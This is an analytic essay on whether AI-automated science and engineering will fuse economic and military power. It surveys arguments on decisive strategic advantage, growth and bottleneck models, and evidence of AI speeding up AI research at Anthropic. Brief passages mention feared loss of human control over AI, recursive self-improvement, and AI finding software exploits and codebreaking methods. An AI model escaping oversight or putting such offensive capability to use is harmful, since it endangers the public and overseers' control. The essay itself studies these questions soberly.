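# AI-automated research and the joining of economic and military power

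## The claim that automated research joins economic and military power

Scientific strength has long been one source of national power, alongside population, industry and armed forces. Since about 2024, a number of AI researchers, company heads and security officials have argued that advanced artificial intelligence will make science more important to national power. In their view, AI strengthens a state mainly by speeding up science and engineering. Because the same research effort can produce both new industries and new weapons, a country's wealth and military strength would then both depend on its capacity for automated research.

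A better superconductor would have both economic and military uses. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but the ones in use today work only when very cold, which makes them expensive to run. One that worked at higher temperatures would let grid operators move power over long distances with almost no loss. It would also make hospital MRI scanners cheaper, since most now need liquid helium to cool their magnets. The same material, even if developed for scanners, could help navies find submarines. Superconducting detectors pick up very faint magnetic disturbances, including those that a submarine's metal hull causes. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that higher working temperatures would make such detectors practical in the field, perhaps in large networks. Russia and three NATO countries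 keep nuclear missiles on submarines because submarines are hard to find. Researchers already use AI to search for better superconductors, though nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026.

### The basic terms

Research and development (R&D) covers the work from an initial discovery to a working design. For a weapon, the next stage is fielding, which means testing the design, producing it in quantity and training people to use it.

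*Research capacity* means what a country or firm can discover and design in a given time. It depends on researchers, human or AI, and on computing power, laboratories and data. Computing power can vary widely even within one country. Jason Pruet, then head of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the laboratory's Venado computer has 2,500 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while a typical university might have 50 or 100 (Dickman, 2025, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*). Data can be just as uneven. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) proposes to build advanced AI models "for defense and research" from its own experimental records, which include weapons test results that no university holds.

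*Automated research* means research tasks that AI systems, rather than people, carry out. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagined AI as a "virtual biologist". It would choose experiments, run them through laboratory robots or by instructing human staff, and invent new methods of measurement, rather than just analyse results that others had gathered. Under the definition used here, if AI designs an experiment and a technician does the pipetting, only the design counts as automated research.

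A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The weights can be stored in a file, so a thief could copy a model's research ability in a way that isn't possible with a university's physics department.

*Dual use* describes anything with both civilian and military applications. The idea is much older than AI. Pruet and colleagues cite the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but it later transformed naval warfare by bringing more countries within reach of European navies.

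The last term, *decisive advantage*, means a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. It comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). The 2023 paper tightens the definition by requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. Bostrom applied the term to an AI system or the project that built one. Writers on national security apply it to states, and they usually set the bar somewhat lower than world domination. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build AI, the test is whether the leader could undermine a nuclear power's ability to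 threaten retaliation credibly.

A decisive strategic advantage, however strictly defined, is always relative to what rivals have. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

### The argument in four premises

The argument appears in many versions, often with steps missing. Written out in full, it runs as follows.

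1. AI can do much of the work of science and engineering.
2. This, more than AI's other uses, is what gives a state its advantage.
3. The same research capacity yields both industries and weapons, so nobody can any longer tell economic advantage from military advantage.
4. States will therefore control the capacity itself.

The claim about science and engineering can be stronger or weaker. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defend a strong version, in which AI drives a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with people walking on the moon in mid-1929 and about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. A much milder speed-up would still satisfy the premise as worded, but it would give far weaker support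 to the rest of the argument.

Premise 2 is that research matters most among AI's uses. The other uses include ordinary work across the economy, called broad automation, and direct military work in planning, intelligence and cyberattack. Someone could expect brilliant AI scientists and still think that ordinary office work matters more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave an early account of how research might come to matter most in the online discussion below *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book. He imagined a sudden change in what the world's resources are worth. If AI research capacity went quickly from a small part of the total value to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Christiano thought this was not too likely, and less likely if people saw it coming.

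Premise 3 contains two claims joined by the word "so". The first is that research yields both industries and weapons, which is dual use on a large scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the past century's engineering achievements includes jet aircraft, radar and the atomic bomb alongside penicillin, transistor radios and synthetic fertiliser. The second claim, that economic and military advantage merge, needs more support than a mixed list. It holds only if a state can quickly move research capacity from one purpose to the other, or if outsiders cannot tell which purpose the research serves. Pruet and colleagues raise the latter possibility when they ask whether AI will make significant discoveries inside a data centre that an adversary has almost no means of observing.

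The final premise is a forecast that governments will treat research capacity as a *controlled strategic asset*, meaning that possessing, using or transferring it requires the state's permission because national power depends on it. Weapons-grade plutonium is a familiar example. Subsidising AI research or buying a great deal of it does not alone amount to this kind of control.

Most people who make the argument also invoke decisive advantage, because it raises the stakes of coming second, but it is not part of the four premises. A state could gain a great deal from automated research, and guard it closely, without ever being able to disarm a nuclear rival.

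### Who holds which premises

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the most capable humans, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to take a country through decades of military technology in a short time, and he compares the resulting gap with the one between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects the lead to hold even against nuclear deterrents. He wants American laboratories secured against Chinese theft and the United States to use its lead to establish a nonproliferation regime.

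Aschenbrenner is less clear about whether research is the main source of the advantage. Once AI has solved robotics, he writes, robot factories will multiply and economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, giving the leader the capacity "to dominate in pure materiel". That military advantage would come from broad automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse call faster discovery a technology explosion and faster production an industrial explosion, and Aschenbrenner's case draws on both.

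Amodei began with civilian research, predicting in 2024 that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that the handful of discoveries behind most progress in biology, such as gene editing, could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has likewise presented AI chiefly as a tool for science and medicine. The best-known example is his company's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and had, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, produced more than 200 million predicted structures. When either man says that AI can do research and that its largest benefits lie there, he is talking primarily about disease, energy and poverty.

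Amodei has since moved much closer to the security argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a national security adviser facing a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. He lists military domination and economic disruption as separate worries, and notes that economic disruption could arise even if the new country traded peacefully. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he connects the two. He thinks such AI will probably become any country's "dominant source of military and economic power", and illustrates this with a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to weapons R&D, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to general scientific advancement, and so on. A government could presumably reassign them quickly, which is the idea behind premise 3.

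Pruet's background was in nuclear weapons. While still at Los Alamos, he told Dickman that AI felt like "the next great foundation for scientific progress" and was increasingly likely to bring nations "strategic and potentially decisive advantages". After moving to OpenAI, he and his co-authors treated this as a planning problem. Defence ministries buy submarines and other equipment on the assumption that science will advance at roughly its historical pace. The paper opens with a scenario that would break that assumption, a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing. It frames several of the four premises as research questions. It cites Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, but also the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful. The paper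 concludes that the case for acceleration is growing stronger, but leaves open whether acceleration would bring a decisive advantage.

### How the premises come apart

The argument depends on a series of steps, and a reader can reject any of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps that differ over which steps they accept. The "dominance" camp, which includes Aschenbrenner, expects AI to speed up both AI research and military technology until the leader can neutralise everyone else. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work and greatly speed up science, but does not expect it to produce military technology that would let one country prevail over all the others. People in this camp can accept nearly everything Amodei said about medicine in 2024 and still reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

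Members of the "extinction" camp largely share the dominance camp's expectations about how fast and how far AI will develop, so they accept that automated research would be powerful. But they think that people will lose control of the AI, so no state would gain the advantage described in premise 2.

Some doubts concern whether research advances can be turned into weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which gives reason to doubt that AI will soon let anyone manufacture weapons fast enough for a decisive advantage. This doubt is compatible with accepting all the claims about AI scientists. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

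Others accept the advantage but attribute it to a different source. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a national project that takes the research route, automating the development of AI and then of other technologies. It also describes a second route, in which AI systems that can replace human workers give their developer a large economic lead, which the developer might then turn into lasting control. A government that took this second route would rely on AI for its power while rejecting premise 2.

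State control is also a separate question. Pruet thinks AI research is strategically vital, but in 2025 he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the picture of an arms race. He wanted the government to build large computers and open them to universities, modeled on the publicly funded particle accelerators built after the Second World War. He also thought that managing the risks might take new international agreements. His proposal gives the state a leading role in supplying research capacity, which is very different from requiring researchers to get the state's permission to use it.

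A person can also favour state control without believing that economic and military power have merged. Amodei's proposed testing regime would let the American government block a frontier model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated R&D that could make the other three worse. All four endanger the public, and each would justify the same law in a country with no military rivals.

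## How AI turns computing power into research

The first premise, that AI can do much of the work of science and engineering, requires that a country can turn computing power into discoveries. Chips run many copies of an AI model. The copies propose ideas and discard those they can rule out by reasoning or calculation. Experiments then test the rest. The amount of research produced depends heavily on the slowest stage.

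### From chips to tested ideas

Once a company has a model that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its computing power allows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate this number by multiplying the available computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms, then dividing by the computing power one copy needs. Doubling the efficiency therefore doubles the number of copies the company can run on the same chips.

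*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms add a threefold gain. Together these increase effective computing power 11.25-fold a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold. Even if spending stopped growing, the report calculates, a fixed AI workload would get at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The number of AI systems doing research may grow more slowly, because more advanced models may need much more computing power per copy. A laboratory might also prefer a few copies that think for a long time to many that answer quickly.

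AI has a clear advantage in proposing ideas because it is trained on such a wide range of text. In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a recorded San Francisco Fed talk, the economist Benjamin Jones compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Most new ideas combine existing ones, but each scientist is an expert on only a short stretch of the corridor. Papers tend to have less impact the further scientists stray from their earlier work, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. A language model can draw on every field at once. Specialised models can also search one field on a scale that no team could manage. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists previously knew. Jones likens these suggestions to labels on the doors. Somebody still has to make each material and find out what it is good for.

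A computer can test some ideas by running a program or checking a proof line by line. Other ideas need experiments. In AI research, these experiments also run on computers, where researchers train trial models to see whether a new method works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. An AI company can therefore use its chips both to run AI researchers and to run their experiments. In medicine or chemistry, chips can run the AI researchers, but the experiments need reagents, instruments, patients and time.

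### The growth equation

Economists commonly describe the pace of progress with an equation of this form:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, usually measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and g is its yearly growth rate. S is research effort, measured as the number of effective researchers. The constant α sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for work being duplicated when many people do research at the same time. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

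MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about 68%, and a 10% advance in technology lowers the rate of progress by about a fifth if the number of researchers stays the same. Steady progress therefore requires a growing research workforce. If the workforce grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

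*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) is the source for the value of β. It compared research spending with results across the American economy. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had not risen, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. The same pattern appeared in crop yields, cancer and heart disease, and computer chips. By the time of the study, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research effort grew tenfold a year, in line with effective computing power, it would increase 18-fold in about 15 months.

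When the technology being improved is AI, better algorithms also add to S, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Many technologies feed back into their own development to some extent. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which must have saved Xerox's engineers some time, yet photocopiers did not improve explosively. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress can keep speeding up without more chips or people only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Their rough calculation in September 2026 put the feedback below that threshold, though it was getting stronger.

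### When experiments run short

The growth equation treats research effort as one quantity. Really it has several ingredients, and any of them can become a *bottleneck*, an input whose scarcity limits what more of the others can achieve. A simple formula with two ingredients shows how much this matters:

R = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is the amount of thinking and E is the number of experiments. ρ (rho) determines how easily thinking and experiments can replace each other. Economists usually report this as the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). An elasticity of zero means that thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A high elasticity means that thinking can largely make up for missing experiments.

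Suppose L and E both start at 1, so R is also 1. AI then multiplies thinking by 1,000 while the number of experiments stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, the thinking term shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.026, while the experiment term stays at 0.5. Raising their sum, 0.526, to the power 1/ρ gives a research output of about 4.5. Even unlimited thinking would only reduce the thinking term to zero, bringing output to just over 5. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times E. The same thousandfold increase then gives about 32 times the output, and further increases in thinking can raise output without limit.

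The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, applies it to AI research as an illustration. The article concludes that, with this value, AI systems improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. But Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for research itself and could not rule out a value of 1 or more.

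Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's mix of the two changed as their relative prices changed. Computing power became much cheaper compared with salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, they could easily substitute one for the other, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

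Whitfill and Wu then reanalyzed the same 27 observations, assuming that useful experiments must grow with frontier models. The cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table shows what the candidate values imply for the formula above.

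| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 330 | no limit |

The data cannot settle which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing power was always one-third of training computing power, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. More fundamentally, their data show how companies employed human researchers within the range of prices they faced, and nobody has observed a laboratory increase its thinking a thousandfold without running more experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent economic model, assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks and leaves experimental computing power to later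 work.

Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and suggest that AI companies could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Either method would estimate the elasticity only for AI research, and it could be quite different for battery chemistry or vaccine design.

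### Problems whose answers are cheap to check

Experiments matter much less if a researcher can easily check whether an answer is right. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) base an argument about military competition on this point. They imagine six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. They assume the team produces one promising idea a year, though they think a real team would be much slower. They compare this team with AI systems that can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining".

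The team costs 6 × $20,000 × 12, or $1.44 million, per idea. If a thousand AI attempts cost $300, each attempt costs 30 cents, and the team's yearly salary would buy 4.8 million of them. The AI is therefore the better buy unless its chance of success per attempt is below one 4.8-millionth of the team's chance per idea. If the team's idea has a one-in-ten chance of working, the AI breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 48 million per attempt.

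The AI's advantage shrinks quickly as testing gets more expensive. Suppose every idea, whether from the team or the AI, needs a $1,000 test. The AI is then the better buy as long as its success rate is less than about 1,440 times lower than the team's. That limit falls to about 15 times with a $100,000 test and about 1.1 times with a $10 million test, at which point the AI's ideas have to succeed nearly as often as the team's.

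The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. A million attempts by copies of one model may repeat the same few approaches, and if the model cannot reach the right idea, more attempts won't help. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents would find. They conclude that the United States has to try this itself on a large scale, since a rival needs only one success and would probably keep it secret.

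Many civilian problems have answers that are easy to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and AI has already produced one for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Programmers can time a new algorithm to see whether it is faster, or run a test suite on translated code. Within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making finished models run efficiently, where results are easy to check, than with designing new architectures, where a proper check may require an expensive training run.

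Among military uses, codebreaking is close to the ideal case because anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors together. Finding flaws in software is similar, because an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them.

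Generous and colleagues also list shaped charges, which are explosives designed to concentrate their force, and new ways of identifying undersea vehicles. These examples fit less well. A designer can test a charge cheaply in simulation, and an analyst can try a detection method on old sonar recordings, but these checks are only as good as the simulation or the recordings, and the recordings may not include a rival's newest submarine.

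For many other problems, a reliable check is slow or expensive. A new drug needs human trials, since a molecule that binds well to its target can still poison the patient. Particle physicists may need a new accelerator to decide between theories. Missile designers eventually have to fly the missile, and a navy cannot run a thousand attempts overnight to learn whether a hull will stay quiet for 30 years.

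This difference may favour attackers. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that building something usually requires every step to work, while doing damage may require disrupting only one. An AI that is superb at software but mediocre at everything else might therefore add little to economic growth but still help someone hack the financial system. A country could gain a dangerous cyber capability well before automated research did much for its industries.

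### Jones's task model

Most research projects combine checks that take few resources with checks that take many, along with writing, fundraising, calibrating instruments and other tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research project as a set of such tasks. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks limit one another.

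The last of these depends on how the tasks combine. Jones thinks research usually behaves more like a *harmonic mean* than an ordinary average. In an ordinary average, such as an exam score, strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. But a perfect guidance system can't make up for a rocket's missing engine. A harmonic mean gives low values much more weight than high ones, so the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is only 2. It corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 in the earlier formula.

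The model gives a simple upper limit. Let w be the share of the research budget that goes to people, which is about two-thirds in American and other rich-country data. Let h be the fraction of today's human tasks that people continue to do after AI arrives. If machines become infinitely productive at everything else, and the budget and prices stay the same, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h·w)²

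With no new automation, h is 1 and the limit is 2.25. Even infinitely good machines would only slightly more than double the rate of progress, because people would still do the same tasks at the same speed. If AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, the limit would be 4, and if it took over 90%, the limit would be 225.

AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before tenfold progress became possible. Beyond that point, taking over more tasks greatly reduces how good AI has to be at each one. Machines would need to become about 100 times as productive as today if 60% of human tasks were automated, but only 10 times as productive if 80% were.

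These figures overstate AI's effect in one respect, because "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If AI could do only half of the work that machines and materials now do, and took no tasks from people, making it infinitely productive would speed up progress by 44%. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics.

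The best evidence for the harmonic mean is a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the relationship separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks held each other back in every field, and the harmonic mean was a good fit in the median field. But the study compared teams of people of differing ability, so it did not measure what happens when a machine takes over a task.

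History gives some further support. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match. AlphaFold's predictions help drug designers, who still have to run a long series of experiments afterwards. These examples mostly concern machines that did one task very well. An AI system that could do most of a scientist's tasks would be a different case, as Jones's own formula shows. The model also takes the list of tasks as given, but a good enough AI might reach the same result with fewer experiments.

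### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that abundant thinking would largely overcome these limits. Their forecast of a hundred years of technological progress in ten starts from the growth equation. For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, rather than tenfold, because some work is duplicated. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual rate, because ideas would become harder to find ten times as quickly. Over a decade, that growth multiplies research effort by about 29, which brings the total increase to roughly 600-fold.

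They expect AI to supply far more than that. The decade they consider starts when AI can collectively match the world's human researchers at almost all the thinking that research requires, which they consider likely within two decades and possible within a few years. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing at that point and AI gets no boost from improving its own software, AI research effort grows fivefold a year because algorithms become more efficient and more chips are available to run models. Over the decade, it grows about ten-millionfold, which by their equation would produce more than 300 years of progress.

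The result depends heavily on the form of the equation at such extreme values. MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a version in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments to finish. In that version, ten million times the effort raises the growth rate about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that the case is then no longer clear.

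The treatment of experiments matters even more. To account for laboratories and equipment, they assume that thinking and physical inputs combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and they give thinking a weight of 70% because labour makes up about that share of American research spending. On that assumption, more thinking can always compensate for a shortage of experiments, but much more of it is needed. They therefore raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold, already rounded up, to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still easily exceeds.

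With an elasticity of 0.7, the same 70% weight and no growth in physical inputs, even unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only about 17-fold, far short of 600-fold. To reach 600-fold, the world's laboratories, equipment and experiments would have to expand about 37-fold during the decade, and even more at Jones's value of 0.5. The forecast therefore requires either an elasticity near 1 or above, or a very large physical build-up alongside the AI researchers.

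MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect some of both. If experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing and designing each one. AI could get more out of old data, and in fields such as materials science and biochemistry it could often replace experiments with simulations. People whose intellectual work had been taken over by AI could run experiments under its direction until robots replaced them. There would also be a much stronger incentive to build laboratories. These changes could plausibly loosen the bottleneck, but they don't provide an estimate of the elasticity, and the equation leaves out the time it takes to build laboratories.

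They add that the pace of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could together produce a century's worth of advances even if medicine made none. Jones doubts that averages work this way for the economy, which he thinks has bottlenecks of its own on top of those inside each research field. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while overall productivity has roughly tripled, because restaurants, schools and building sites changed much less than computers did.

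Military power need not grow at the same pace as the economy as a whole. A state that learned to break its rivals' codes would have a serious advantage even if its drug trials and construction were as slow as before. But the same shortage of experiments would slow the development of weapons that depend on new materials, engines or sensors.

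## How much research AI does now

The clearest evidence comes from AI companies, whose experiments run on computers rather than in laboratories. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that most of what the public knew about AI and its risks had until then come from the companies.

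### AI research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks on the study, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

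Researchers concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which mostly have clear answers. Their main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

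The figure depends considerably on the analysis method. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in progress, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation. A foreign government that could test only released products might therefore have missed the acceleration.

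METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but thought causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very unsure about it. Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The same details would help a laboratory in a rival country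 just as much as a competitor in San Francisco.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI, rather than extra computing power, is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

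In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under twofold and thought this more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true speedup could plausibly exceed twofold. METR used figures from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

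On 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go. But the prospectus statement is a forecast by a company with an interest in the answer, so it adds little to METR's measurement.

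### How much faster the researchers work

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, starts from a doubling of the overall pace and estimates how much faster methods must improve to produce it. AI models improve partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the doubling itself is uncertain.

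Finding better methods takes both thinking and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under these assumptions, researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

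With an elasticity of 0.7, the value from American manufacturing, the range of 4 to 9 becomes roughly 5 to 26. The staff's figure of 12 falls within this wider range, but it is also close to Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10, so it cannot show which elasticity is right.

Code output gives another rough check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his inference.

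A better general-purpose model has both civilian and military value, because it can write software for a bank or for an air force. Armed forces do not get that value automatically. In late 2025, Generous and colleagues complained that American defence organisations were largely unable to use the most powerful models on many of their most important problems, mostly because they lacked the computing infrastructure and bought things too slowly.

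### Proofs and algorithms

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis limits how far the estimate can be from the true count. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is likely more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

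Alpöge directed the search himself. By his account, which MoveTheNeedle.news summarises in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he worked from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly don't know why, and nobody has a version of the proof that a person could read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

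The proof is very important to mathematics but has almost no direct military use. Knowing that the hypothesis is true does not give codebreakers a method for factoring numbers. Mathematicians had long assumed it was true when they analysed algorithms, so few practical calculations will change.

Williams also reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI released in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers already use approximate computer solutions to them to design airliners, submarines and missiles, and an answer to the mathematicians' question about exact solutions won't improve a submarine's design.

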